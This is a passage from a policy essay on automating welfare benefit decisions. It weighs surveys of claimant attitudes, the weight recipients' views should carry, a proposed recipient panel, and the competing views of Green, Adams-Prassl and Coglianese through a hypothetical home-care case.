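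When the AI and the public servant were equally fast and accurate, British participants leaned slightly towards the person, with an average score of 45.4. But none of the surveys offered an AI that was more accurate than the public servant, so they can't show how claimants would react if software made fewer wrongful refusals. Two of the three also took place in 2022, before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Unease about automation extends beyond claimants. According to the *ADM impact assessment* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, 91 per cent of British adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

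### How much recipients' views should count

An ordinary opinion poll would largely miss the difference between claimants and non-claimants. About 21 per cent of the Americans who answered for themselves were claimants, so the overall average was only about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. A government that followed the average would mostly be following the views of people the system will never assess.

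Recipients' views deserve the most weight on questions they are best placed to answer. They know what an extra month without money is like, and whether they would rather describe their incontinence to a person or a machine. An authority should ask them how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant, and use their answer in setting the system's thresholds. Their opinion on which method makes fewer mistakes should count for much less, because the authority can test that.

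Current recipients don't represent everyone affected, since they don't include people who were wrongly refused or never applied. If recipients could veto any new system, they might block automatic payments that would reach those people. Taxpayers also have a fair claim to decide how much the scheme should cost. A reasonable compromise would be to let a panel of recipients and rejected applicants send a proposal back once, and to make the authority answer the panel's objections publicly. The panel would then have more power than Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients, whose criticism did not stop the Smart Check pilot.

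### People, test results or institutions

Some critics want people to keep making the decisions, others would automate any decision where automation tests better than people, and Green and Adams-Prassl would focus on controlling the system as a whole. All of them could accept automatic pension increases, but they would disagree about how to handle Mrs Hall's case.

If a social worker decides, Mrs Hall can explain her fear of the bath to somebody who can act on it. But requiring a human decision doesn't ensure that the social worker will have time to listen or will judge her fairly.

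Coglianese's right to a better decision would entitle Mrs Hall to whichever method does best in tests. This right is more convincing for bail than for home care, where counting falls and hospital admissions would not show whether she can wash when she wants to. Someone has to choose what the tests measure before anyone can say which method is better.

Institutional control deals with that choice and protects people who never complain. But even a well-run system will make mistakes, so both Green's and Coglianese's proposals have to come with an individual remedy.

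Green and Coglianese would really disagree if software did better in fair tests and the public still rejected it. Green's scheme would allow that, but on Coglianese's view it would deny claimants the better decision they have a right to. Whether to accept the public's decision should depend on why people object. They may reasonably refuse a system that makes it too easy to pursue debts, however accurate it is. It is much harder to justify leaving more disabled people without care because voters who will never need it feel uneasy about computers.
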